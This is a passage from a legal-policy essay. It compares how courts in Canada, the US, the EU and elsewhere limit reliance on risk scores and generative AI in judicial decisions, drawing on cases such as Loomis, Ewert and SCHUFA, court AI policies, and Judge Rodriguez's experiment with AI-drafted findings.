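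In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that part of the ruling by seven votes to two. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. Justice Wagner wrote for the majority that Ewert had to show that the service had failed to take those steps, not that a score was inaccurate. The service had known about the concerns since 2000. It had tested other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous inmates, but it had done no research on these five. To keep using them, it would have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and it might then have to modify or abandon them.

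Both courts knew that a relevant study of the tools had not been done. Bradley required presentence reports to include a caution about this and left each judge to decide how to respond to it. Wagner required the agency that used the tools to do the research. Wagner's approach is better because a corrections department has data that a sentencing judge lacks. The Canadian duty also covers any information the correctional service uses, so a court applying it does not have to decide whether a score was "determinative". Ewert could therefore win even though his scores were only one factor in the decisions about him.

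The two dissenters thought that "information" meant facts such as age and criminal record, and that the service only had to record test scores correctly. Bradley took a similar view of accuracy in *Loomis*, emphasizing that Loomis could check the answers behind his scores. Wagner persuasively replied that the government had defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's judgment, which is true only if someone has validated them.

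Ewert's victory was still modest. The court declared that the correctional service had broken the law, but its plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), notes that he would have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision. His constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates. Loomis also made constitutional claims, so he might have lost in Canada too without a statute like the one Ewert relied on.

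Wagner also left open how much difference between groups would be acceptable, and by which measure, the issue that divided ProPublica and Northpointe.

### A human decision-maker

Virginia passed a law in 2025 on AI tools in criminal justice. Its sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that the aim was "preventing over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools". The wording changed considerably before it was enacted. The table shows how each version would apply to an imaginary judge who imprisons everyone with a risk score of 8 or more and considers nothing else.

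| Version | Main rule | The imaginary judge's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | No decision may rely solely on a tool without documented human oversight | Allowed, if the judge records reasons for accepting the scores |
| As passed by the House | A tool's output may not be the sole basis for a decision | Forbidden |
| As enacted | A human must make the decision | Allowed |

The first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) would have required a written rationale for accepting, modifying or rejecting a tool's output. This requirement resembles Justice Abrahamson's proposal that judges explain their use of a score, although the bill does not make clear whether the duty applied when a judge also had other reasons. The House version, summarized by the Virginia Public Access Project (2025), matches the narrowest reading of "determinative".

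The enacted text, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), contains neither rule. It requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision, and bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It also leaves the use of a tool's output open to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which preserves existing objections without creating new ones.

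This law would not have helped Loomis, because a human judge, Horne, sentenced him. The statute does not limit the weight of a score or require independent reasons, so it does less than the Wisconsin rule to prevent over-reliance, Hayes's main concern. But it applies more broadly, covering prosecution, parole and prison supervision as well as sentencing, and it would stop an agency from letting software deny parole automatically.

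By the time of *Loomis*, several states had taken nearly the opposite approach and required courts to obtain or consider risk assessments. In Kansas, for example, the Court of Appeals explained in *Walls* that staff must, with limited exceptions, complete an LSI-R for anyone facing probation, either before sentencing or within 45 days after probation starts. A judge then may not order community corrections for anyone who scores below moderate risk, regardless of the judge's own view.

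Even when officials must consider a score, it may have little influence on their decisions, as Kentucky's experience with bail showed. One has to look at what officials do with a score to know how much influence it has.

### A score that amounts to the decision

The European Union's highest court took that approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the information it held on her and delete some data that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

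Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that no such decision had taken place, because a computer produced the score and a lender then decided about the loan. A Virginia-style rule would accept that argument if a person at the lender had approved the refusal.

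In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if the lender formally decides later. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was fully automated. It also concluded that the score affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low.

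The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to avoid. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Loomis was in much the same position because Horne sentenced him without knowing how Northpointe had calculated his risk scores, and Northpointe had not made the sentencing decision.

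The judgment does not ban credit scoring. Article 22 permits automated decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law met the last condition. People subject to such a decision are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", whereas Loomis had no comparable right against Northpointe.

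Article 22 would not apply to a criminal sentence even in Europe, because a separate EU directive covers data processing by criminal justice authorities. As an analogy, though, the judgment offers a different test of influence, under which a judge's independent reasons would matter less if sentences almost always followed the score.

Loomis would probably have lost under the European test too. The European court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog 2023), and Loomis had no similar evidence about Wisconsin judges. The closest evidence from the state, the Dane County bail trial, weighs against him because commissioners often rejected the tool's advice. The Kansas rule on community corrections fits the European test much better, because a low score always has the same result.

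A weakness of the European test is that decisions can match a tool's advice without depending on it, as the bail trials showed. A court that applied the test to sentencing would need to compare decisions made with and without the score.

### The EU's rules for AI in courts

The EU has also legislated directly on judges' use of AI. Its AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them and must meet standards for accuracy and record-keeping. These duties apply before anyone is harmed, so a defendant would not first have to prove that the system affected the sentence.

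The EU AI Act's rules for Annex III systems are not in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

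## The same line in court policies on generative AI

European judges are still waiting for the AI Act's rules, but many American courts already have policies on AI. Most concern generative AI, which produces text on request, such as a summary of testimony or a draft ruling. The policies generally let AI help judges while leaving the decision to them, much as Bradley let a COMPAS score inform a sentence but not determine it. There is little evidence that the policies took this idea from *Loomis*, though, and most don't require judges to give independent reasons, as *Loomis* did.

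### Guidelines that cover risk scores and chatbots

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) gives American judges guidelines that apply to both kinds of tool. Five judges and a professor of computer science and law wrote the guidelines as members of an American Bar Association working group, and the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal institute, published them in its journal. The six speak only for themselves, and no court has to follow the guidelines.

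They define AI broadly enough to include software that classifies or predicts, so a program like COMPAS would count. They tell judges to use "great caution" with tools that help them decide on pretrial release or "consequences following a criminal conviction", and they consider it critically important how developers trained these tools and tested them for validity, reliability and bias. The advice overlaps with the Wisconsin cautions about race and the missing validation study, and like those cautions, it doesn't tell a judge whether to set a score aside if nobody has tested the tool.

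Dixon and colleagues also warn judges about anchoring on an AI tool's answer and about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because it matches what one already believes. Horne's remark that the COMPAS scores "reinforced" his view could describe either sensible corroboration or confirmation bias.

Another of their concerns, which hardly arose in *Loomis*, is that a judge who asks an AI tool for analysis may receive information that "the parties have not had an opportunity to address or rebut". Bradley rejected Loomis's comparison with *Gardner*, the case about the withheld presentence report, because Horne and Loomis had the same COMPAS report. A chatbot's answer usually appears only on the judge's screen, so her reasoning would not apply. A defendant who learned that the judge had consulted a chatbot about his sentence would have a better argument under *Gardner* than Loomis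 had.

The guidelines list fourteen acceptable uses, including doing legal research, creating timelines, summarizing briefs and exhibits, and checking whether the parties have misstated the law. AI may proofread a draft opinion and help draft routine administrative orders, but the list includes no other orders. Nothing on the list involves recommending an outcome. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* reproduces most of the guidelines but leaves out this list. A Texas judge who reads only that version learns that AI must not replace human judgment but gets few examples of acceptable uses.

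### Four levels of risk

*Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), from the Thomson Reuters Institute/National Center for State Courts AI Policy Consortium, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. Drafting an email is minimal risk, while drafting an opinion or doing legal research is moderate risk. Predicting recidivism for bail or sentencing is high risk because it may affect a person's rights, so a human must review the output and make the decision. Courts should not use AI at all to automate decisions about incarceration.

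Under these principles, a judge could therefore use COMPAS at sentencing, as long as AI was never "the final arbiter". A judge who read the whole file and chose prison because of a high score would still be the final arbiter. Brooks, the imaginary defendant who would have received probation without his score, would have no grounds to object. In practice, the consortium's standard is closer to Virginia's requirement of a human decision-maker than to the but-for reading of *Loomis*.

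The principles are also too lenient about drafting opinions. An opinion that sends someone to prison affects that person's rights at least as much as a risk score does. The consortium may have assumed that the judge has already decided the case and only wants help with the wording. If the judge asks for a draft before deciding, the tool proposes an outcome. The checks for moderate risks cover citations, accuracy and quality, so they might not catch this.

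The consortium's self-assessment checklist is more demanding. Judges and staff use it to check whether they can "demonstrate the role AI played in any particular task or decision". Horne could only assert that COMPAS had made no difference. Another item covers whether users compare AI-generated content across similar cases, which might help reveal selective use. But judges and staff grade themselves, and a "no" leads only to a personal plan for improvement.

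The National Center for State Courts' *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* (2024) is mostly about accuracy, confidentiality and fake evidence. It tells courts to presume that AI output contains errors and probably bias, and to have a human expert review it. It also suggests that relying on AI output could arguably break two judicial ethics rules, one against ex parte communications (communications with the judge that exclude the parties) and one against judges investigating facts on their own. Many later policies don't address this problem.

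### State policies

In *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (2025), Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, compares the policies of several state courts, including Utah's. Under Utah's interim rules, adopted in October 2023, judges and staff "may not rely solely on AI-generated content". This matches the narrowest reading of "determinative" in *Loomis*.

Utah allows AI for legal research and drafting documents, but a judicial officer must review any output about a case to check that the information is accurate and that the law has been applied properly to the facts. Browning objects that this seems to let a tool apply the law, and asks whether that is the same as deciding the case. It often is, because once a judge has settled what happened and what the law requires, there may be little left to decide. The review helps, but a judge who starts from a finished draft is exposed to the anchoring that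 Dixon and colleagues describe.

New Jersey's January 2024 principles permit AI for select purposes such as "preliminary gathering and organization" and promise that it will never replace judges' autonomy. Browning finds them too vague to guide anyone. Utah's policy was too specific, since it approved particular versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard that soon became obsolete. Delaware's October 2024 policy avoids technical detail and forbids judges and staff to "delegate their decision-making function" to generative AI. The policy makes clear who must decide, but a judge who signs an AI draft with few changes could sincerely deny having delegated anything.

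New York's court system adopted an interim AI policy in October 2025. Its central rule, quoted in Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct*, is that AI "must not be treated as a substitute for human judgment, discretion, or decision-making". Judges and staff may use AI to draft documents, generate ideas and summarize data, but they must complete training first, use only approved tools and review everything the tools produce.

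ChatGPT was on the list of tools in October 2025, according to Ballard, but Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, writes that by May 2026 the court system had removed it and blocked it on court devices. Lebovits, a New York judge, also writes that asking a tool to help with research or drafting does not delegate the decision, but that a judge crosses the line when AI replaces the judge's "independent evaluation of the record and the law".

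Lebovits would be stricter than *Loomis* in requiring the judge to have evaluated the case independently. Bradley required independent reasons that support the sentence, but a judge could find good reasons after adopting an AI tool's conclusion. Lebovits's requirement is harder to check, because a court can read a judge's reasons in the transcript but can't see whether the judge worked them out alone.

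The New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026) summarizes findings that support "strict limits on AI", particularly when it assists with decisions such as bail and sentencing. The committee's findings are advisory and do not bind judges.

Other states have chosen different methods. LLRX's *Courts Adapt to the Challenges of Generative AI* reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted an interim policy on generative AI, while Arizona's amended a comment in its code of judicial conduct. Under that comment, since January 2026, judges' competence has included knowing the benefits and risks of the technology relevant to their work. California left the details to individual courts. Its rule, reproduced in *Part 2 · Administration of the Judicial Branch*, required every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a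 policy by December 15, 2025.

### The *Judicious Judge's Guide*

In August 2026, five of the six people who wrote the Sedona guidelines published a longer guide, which eDiscovery Today summarizes in *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs*. The guide describes generative AI as "a tool, not a decisionmaker" and suggests nineteen uses, with safeguards for each.

The group has become stricter on risk scores. In 2025 its members recommended great caution with tools used in bail and sentencing. The new guide lists opaque risk assessments for these decisions among the high-risk and generally inappropriate uses and advises judges to avoid them. COMPAS is probably opaque in this sense because its weights are secret. If so, the guide recommends against a use that Bradley expressly allowed.

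The guide also counts weighing evidence and judging witnesses' credibility as tasks that judges should not delegate. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the guide, describes trying out generative AI in chambers to summarize evidence and draft factual findings (Rodriguez 2026). This permitted help can come close to the tasks reserved for judges, because a factual finding often depends on which witness the judge believes. The tool is only helping with the writing if Rodriguez has already decided whom to believe. If he leaves that choice to the tool, he has delegated the weighing of evidence, even though the finding could be worded the same way.

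### Whether the policies come from *Loomis*

The documents contain little evidence that courts took a rule about risk scores and extended it to chatbots. Neither the Sedona guidelines nor the two publications from the National Center for State Courts mention *Loomis* or COMPAS, although the guidelines and the 2025 principles discuss predictive tools in criminal cases.

Browning cites *Loomis* directly, but in a law journal article, not a court policy. He quotes Bradley's advice that the justice system "must keep up with the research and continuously assess the use ..." to show that judges should understand AI's limitations and follow its progress. He does not mention the bar on determinative use when quoting it.

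Judicial ethics is a more likely source than *Loomis*. Ethics rules have long forbidden judges to delegate their decisions, even to the clerks who write their first drafts. Lebovits writes that New York's policy largely reflects judges' existing duties. The *Judicious Judge's Guide* builds on the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct and calls a judge's personal ownership of rulings "a time-honored concept that long predates GenAI". A court could derive nearly all of the policies described here from this principle without knowing about *Loomis*.

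The National Center for State Courts and the Conference of Chief Justices, which were behind the 2024 guidance on AI, had earlier backed the sentencing guide from which Bradley took part of her standard in *Loomis*. This connection is mostly evidence that the two organizations influenced *Loomis*, and it does not show that the decision influenced them.

### Which parts of the standard the policies share

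The table compares four of the documents with the main parts of *Loomis*. Each cell gives the closest equivalent, even where the match is weak.

| Part of *Loomis* | Dixon and colleagues | AI Policy Consortium | New York's interim policy | *Judicious Judge's Guide* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Fourteen acceptable uses; great caution in bail and after conviction | Four levels of risk; no automated decisions on incarceration | Approved tools only, after training | Nineteen suggested uses; avoid opaque risk tools |
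| Bar on determining the result | Only judges hold judicial authority | AI is never the final arbiter | AI may not substitute for human judgment | AI is not a decision-maker |
| Independent reasons | Verify the output | Review, revise and decide | Review and correct the output | The judge must own the ruling |
| Warnings | Errors, bias and anchoring | Errors, bias and overreliance | Errors, bias and loss of confidentiality | Safeguards for each suggested use |
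| What the parties learn | Disclosure where local rules require it | Disclosure "when appropriate" | Approved Microsoft tools log prompts for audit | Chambers should have disclosure rules |

All four documents keep the decision for the judge, but they mainly regulate who decides, whereas Bradley's rule limits how much a score may influence the sentence. Their requirement is easier to meet, and compliance is easier to prove. A judge who personally signs every order can claim to have complied, however much a draft shaped the result. Of the state rules, Utah's ban on relying "solely" on AI comes closest to limiting influence, but it does so only weakly.

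The policies call for judges to verify AI output rather than give independent reasons for a ruling. They emphasize verification because of recent mistakes. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained nonexistent allegations and made-up quotes. According to Ballard, Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges in October 2025 whether they or their staff had used AI. Verification works well against invented quotations, because anyone can look them up. It does much less to prevent undue influence, since a fully accurate draft can still lead a judge to a result the judge would not otherwise have reached.

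Ordinary law still requires judges to explain many of their rulings. But none of the policies described here seems to contain a requirement comparable to the one in *Loomis*, that a judge explain why the ruling would stand without the generative AI tool's analysis.

The audience for the warnings has also changed. Wisconsin's warnings reach the defense lawyer as well as the judge, while New York requires judges and staff to take three courses before they start using AI. Judges may learn more from training than from a standard paragraph they see every week, but training gives the defense lawyer no warning to quote at a hearing.

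Loomis knew about his score and could argue about it, but under most of these policies, a party might never find out that the judge had used AI. Utah requires staff to tell their judge, but not the parties, when they use AI. Connecticut has gone further by writing a standard statement that a generative tool helped to draft, edit or translate a text and that someone has checked the result. However, judges and staff don't have to use this statement unless the law requires them to cite AI.

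Judges do not tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and it would be pointless to disclose every use of AI to correct punctuation. A sensible disclosure rule might cover only AI output that summarizes evidence, analyzes the law or suggests a result, because a party would most want to challenge those uses.

### Proposals to go further

Some reformers want a flat ban on delegating decisions to AI. In January 2026, the California Senate passed SB 574, which the R Street Institute describes as a first-of-its-kind bill to bar judges from doing so. That description may be too broad, because the bill appears to target lawyers and private arbitrators rather than judges. A ban on delegation would largely match Delaware's policy. A statute would give the rule more force, but it would still have to distinguish delegating a decision from accepting help with one.

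Arizona's proposal would avoid that problem by forbidding the help as well. Andrew Jacobs, a judge on the Arizona Court of Appeals, asked the state's Supreme Court in *R-26-0020 Petition to Add Ariz. R. Supreme Ct. 135* (2026) for a moratorium on generative AI in "core judicial work" through the end of 2029, to allow more study. Samuel Thumma, another judge on that court of appeals, helped write both the Sedona guidelines and the *Judicious Judge's Guide*, which encourage some of the uses that a moratorium might stop.

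Many judges supported the petition. The docket in the Arizona Supreme Court's *R-26-0020 Rule 135, Rules of the Supreme Court* (2026) lists a response from eight current and retired appeals judges, which Jacobs's petition page describes as supportive. Christopher Staring, who leads the other division of the Court of Appeals and chairs the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct, also wrote in favor. He cited lawyers' embarrassing mistakes with AI and worried that a similar incident involving a judge, even an accidental one, could damage public confidence. He acknowledged the heavy demands on trial judges but did not think AI was a good solution yet.

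David Berrey, a critic of the moratorium, compared it to "a prolonged nap". He wanted judges to have the best tools available, make the final decisions themselves and disclose their use of AI. Kevin Heade, a lawyer who supported the petition, disagreed with Berrey about the moratorium but also wanted disclosure rules.

The petition resembles the *Harvard Law Review*'s suggestion that courts restrict risk tools until more studies are available. Its rule would be easier to apply than the one in *Loomis*, because using AI for core work would be a violation whether or not it changed the ruling. But judges would lose harmless or valuable help, such as a check for precedents that both sides missed.

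A moratorium would still be hard to enforce. Berrey asked how anyone would know that AI had been involved in a ruling. According to Lebovits, careful editing can make AI assistance impossible to identify from the finished text, and detection software is notoriously inaccurate. The best evidence comes from draft histories, clerks' emails and logs of what people asked the tool, which the court normally holds. The petition was still pending on June 2, 2026.

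### How many judges use AI

Lebovits cites a December 2025 Northwestern University survey in which more than 60 percent of the 112 federal judges who responded said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. Lebovits writes that use has grown since then.

The sample is small. Even if the 112 judges had been selected at random, the 60 percent figure could be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond.

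AI use looks much lower in state courts. The R Street Institute reports that 17 percent of state courts use generative AI and that 70 percent prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business. These figures are not directly comparable with the federal ones, because they describe courts rather than individual judges and because the Northwestern survey asked about AI tools in general. Policies are spreading, and in 38 states a court system or bar association has issued rules or guidance on AI for legal professionals.

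Most of the AI use that federal judges reported counts as assistance. But "legal research" can mean asking for a list of cases or asking which party should win, and the survey figures do not separate the two. The judges also reported that others in their chambers used AI more than they did, and 39.8 percent reported such use for legal research. A judge who never uses a chatbot may therefore read a clerk's memo that a chatbot helped to write. Utah's rule that staff must tell the judge about their use of AI at least addresses that possibility.

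## Applying the Loomis test to AI-written text

The *Loomis* standard assumes that a tool gives the judge a number and that both sides can see it. Generative AI gives the judge prose, which may later appear in the ruling itself. Scholars have barely begun to ask how the standard would apply to such text. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, traces American courts' caution about AI partly to early experience with risk assessment tools, but it treats tools that predict separately from tools that write. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) examines whether a judge may use generative AI to write a judgment and discusses a Colombian ruling on the question. No widely known article or decision applies the *Loomis* conditions one by one to an AI-written order, though courts in several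 countries have ruled on closely related problems.

### A draft order denying a motion

Suppose the police find a gun in a car and charge the driver, Clark, with possessing it illegally. Clark asks the judge to exclude the gun from his trial. His lawyer argues that he never agreed to the search, that the officer had no good reason to suspect a crime, and that the officer kept him at the roadside longer than the traffic stop required.

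The judge asks a language model to summarize the filings and the hearing transcript. The summary covers the first two arguments in detail and the delay in one sentence. The judge finds the prosecution's case stronger and tells the model to draft an order denying the motion. She edits the draft, checks that every case it cites exists, and signs it.

The judge chose the result after reading the model's summary but before the model wrote the order, so she could truthfully say that she never asked the model to decide. But if the delay was Clark's best argument, he may already have lost the motion before the drafting began.

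Bradley could list the permitted uses of a COMPAS score because a score concerns only the risk of reoffending. An AI-written summary or draft order can affect every question in Clark's motion, including which facts matter, which witness to believe and what legal rule applies. Court policies therefore tend to list tasks, for example allowing AI to summarize but not to decide. Clark's judge followed such a list, but it did not protect him, because a summary has to leave things out.

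A court could set the limit by issue instead, letting a model summarize the history of the case but not the disputed evidence. That would have helped Clark, but it would save much less time, since the disputed evidence usually takes the longest to read.

### What to compare the ruling with

Under the but-for test, the summary was determinative if the judge would have ruled differently without it. The test is clearer for a score, since removing the COMPAS chart would have left the judge with the rest of the same file. But without the summary, Clark's judge would have had to learn about the case in some other way, and whether she would have ruled differently depends on which way. The table is based on the assumption that she would have granted the motion if she had noticed how strong the argument about delay was.

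| What she uses instead of the summary | Argument about delay | Ruling | Was the summary determinative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reading of every page | Noticed | Granted | Yes |
| A hurried reading | Missed | Denied | No |
| A clerk's memo that covers it fully | Noticed | Granted | Yes |
| A clerk's memo that covers it in a sentence | Missed | Denied | No |
| A second summary from the same model, with a different emphasis | Noticed | Granted | Yes |

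The fairest comparison is with the ruling that a careful reading would have produced, because Clark was entitled to a careful reading. But by that measure a clerk's poor memo would often determine a ruling too, and courts don't overturn rulings for that reason.

Asking the judge would help even less than it did in *Loomis*. Horne knew the COMPAS scores when he said they had made no difference. Clark's judge does not know what the summary underplayed, so she can't say how it would have affected her decision.

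Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. A mother wanted a health insurer to waive fees and pay for transport for her autistic son. In January 2023, an appeal judge ruled for the family in a judgment that included questions the judge had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers. The Constitutional Court asked whether a judge or an AI system had decided the case. It found no violation of due process, because the judge had identified the law and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care before turning to ChatGPT.

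This is a sensible test, but the court applied it to the order of steps in the written judgment, which may not be the order in which the judge took them. For example, a judge who consulted a chatbot first can still describe that step last.

When AI text contains invented cases, some courts have acted without asking whether the text changed the result. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court vacated a trial judge's order denying a convicted murderer's motion for a new trial. A prosecutor had largely prepared the order, using AI, and it cited cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial. It told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared.

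Indian courts have taken both approaches in a single case. A trial court had relied on AI-invented judgments when it rejected objections to a report on a disputed property. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh recognized that the judgments were fake, warned trial courts to be careful, and upheld the decision on its merits. In February 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*, the Supreme Court of India was concerned about the process rather than the result, and declared that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error. The justices ordered the trial court not to act on the report while they examined the consequences.

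A rule about process is much easier to apply than the but-for test, though it works only when someone can identify a defect, such as an invented case. Clark's order contains no such defect, and its one-sentence account of the delay might be accurate.

### Reasons that the model wrote

Clark's order gives several pages of reasons, nearly all of them written by the model. The order meets Bradley's requirement of independent reasons if "independent" means only that they rest on law and evidence. If it means that the judge would have reached them without the model, a reader can't tell from the order whether it complies.

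Two courts in the Argentine province of Chubut disagreed about this in a robbery case. In June 2025, a judge in the town of Esquel convicted a man and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defense appealed, mainly over the evidence, and did not mention AI. But the appeals judges noticed a leftover line in the judgment that described point IV as re-edited and "ready to copy and paste". Point IV rejected the defense's objections to two central pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car.

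In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, an appeals court, annulled the conviction on its own initiative. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that neither the parties nor the appeals court could trace the trial judge's reasoning, because nobody knew what he had asked the model to do. She thought he had probably delegated the decision to it. The word "re-edited" could also mean that he wrote the passage himself and asked the model to polish it.

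In March 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the conviction, subject to the rest of the appeal. It held in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that an appeals court reviews the reasons in a judgment, not the tools the judge used to produce them. Judges deliberate in secret, so they do not have to list their materials. Chubut's rules require real human control over AI, but a breach voids a judgment only if it substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused concrete harm.

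Wisconsin's appeals courts would probably reason similarly, since they too look mainly at a judge's stated reasons. The approach is workable and prevents a stray sentence from undoing a sound conviction. But it requires defendants to show harm while allowing judges to withhold the best evidence of it. Estefanía acknowledged that the appeals court would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover line. Loomis had a similar problem because he had to prove that a secret formula had made the judge rely on his gender.

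An article in the Daily Journal argues that judges earn legitimacy by openly explaining the reasoning that led them to a decision. On that view, an order that contains good reasons can still mislead Clark if the judge adopted them only after the model supplied them.

### Error rates for text

Researchers can measure the accuracy of COMPAS by checking whether people are charged again within two years. Some errors in AI text, such as invented cases and wrong quotations, are equally easy to count. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which legal AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

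Even a reliable figure of this kind would be hard to turn into a useful warning. If a tool errs in 17 percent of queries and a judge asks five questions, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent. The figure does not show which answer is wrong or whether the mistake matters to the ruling. A vendor can also replace the model behind the tool, and the old model's error rate may be a poor guide to the new model's.

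Omissions are even harder to measure, because someone has to decide what a good summary of Clark's motion would contain, and his lawyer and the prosecutor would probably disagree. A warning that the model "may omit relevant information" would be true of every summary, including one written by a clerk.

### Judge Rodriguez's experiment

Judge Xavier Rodriguez's experiment with AI-drafted findings is a useful start on testing such text. Rodriguez had presided over a challenge to Texas's 2021 election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. In *Judging AI* (2025), he describes loading about a thousand documents into Merlin, a legal document search platform that includes a language model. His chambers used it to find evidence while working on the case.

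Rodriguez also compared Merlin's summaries with his staff's. Merlin took seconds to describe the curbside voting process from several witnesses' testimony, while an intern covered one witness's testimony from one day. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and would have preferred it for copying into an opinion.

He tested Merlin's drafting only after publishing his ruling on a provision that restricted paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots, and he kept that ruling out of the system. The AI draft therefore could not have influenced his decision, and he could compare it with his own ruling.

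Rodriguez's first prompt asked for a full legal opinion on the free speech challenge. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced twelve pages, of which only two or three were relevant. It discussed other provisions and even parties whom the court had dismissed from the case. It applied the same demanding legal standard that Rodriguez had, but he suspected this was only because the plaintiffs, who favored that standard, had filed more briefs. Such an influence would be hard to catch in an ordinary review, because a judge who agreed with the standard would have no reason to ask why the model had applied it.

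The second prompt asked only for facts, under detailed headings, and Rodriguez called the ten-page result impressive. The result named specific activities that groups had canceled and quoted officials who were unsure what the law covered. But the prompt asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the provision had limited the plaintiffs' speech, not for evidence that it had done little harm. The experiment shows that the model could support a conclusion the judge had already reached, but not that it would have given an undecided judge a balanced account.

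Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones would probably stay closer to the question, but they would still tend to give one-sided findings in reply to a one-sided prompt. A court could build a better test from closed cases. It would give a model neutral prompts, then ask lawyers to list what the model's summaries and the clerks' summaries had left out, without telling them which were which. The results would at least show judges how the model compared with their clerks.

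Rodriguez has since changed his practice. In 2025 he wrote that he would not currently use generative AI to draft orders he filed. Wu reports that by April 2026 he sometimes had AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knew well, after deciding on the result. He also uses AI before hearings to build timelines, suggest questions for lawyers and look for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. He says he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes". Although he decides before asking for a draft, AI may still influence his decision through the preparation, as it did for Clark's judge.

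### What the losing side can see

Unlike Loomis, who saw his scores, Clark receives an order with the judge's signature and no sign that a model summarized his arguments.

Appeals judges can be nearly as poorly informed. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit reversed Rodriguez's ruling on the canvassing provision in *La Union del Pueblo Entero versus Abbott*, because the plaintiffs had not met the high standard for striking down a law before anyone had enforced it and the injunction violated state officials' immunity. In a footnote, the court mentioned a newspaper interview in which Rodriguez described using AI in a case about Texas election law. The court said it was "uncertain" whether this was the same case, and warned that the public must not think that judges outsource their judgment.

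Rodriguez wrote in his article that he tested AI drafting on the canvassing claim only after publishing the ruling, which settles much of this. The footnote shows that secrecy can hurt judges too. An appeals court raised doubts about a judge who had been unusually open about AI, without evidence that AI had affected his decision. A defendant whose judge has never spoken about AI has much less information about whether the judge used it.

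Clark's constitutional argument under *Gardner* is also weaker than it first appears. *Gardner* protects a defendant's chance to answer information that the judge relied on. If the model used only the filings and the transcript, Clark has already seen all the underlying information. He needs a chance to correct the model's summary of it, and *Gardner* does not clearly give him one.

### The comparison with clerks

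The best argument for keeping the *Loomis* standard is that judges have never written every word they sign. Clerks draft opinions, courts reuse templates, and winning lawyers prepare proposed orders. Rodriguez points out that a judge can copy the winning side's brief uncritically without help from AI. In Payne's case, the lawyer who drafted the order was trying to keep her in prison. A model has no client, so its draft might well be less partisan than the lawyer's.

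Published reasons can also be checked in ways that a secret score cannot. The Fifth Circuit repeated the usual rule that appeals courts decide legal questions afresh, so if Clark's order misstates the law on roadside delays, an appeals court can correct it regardless of who wrote it. His lawyer can compare each factual statement with the transcript, and some software speeds this up by linking each sentence to its source. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge, and her clerks use AI to look for invented cases before they issue orders.

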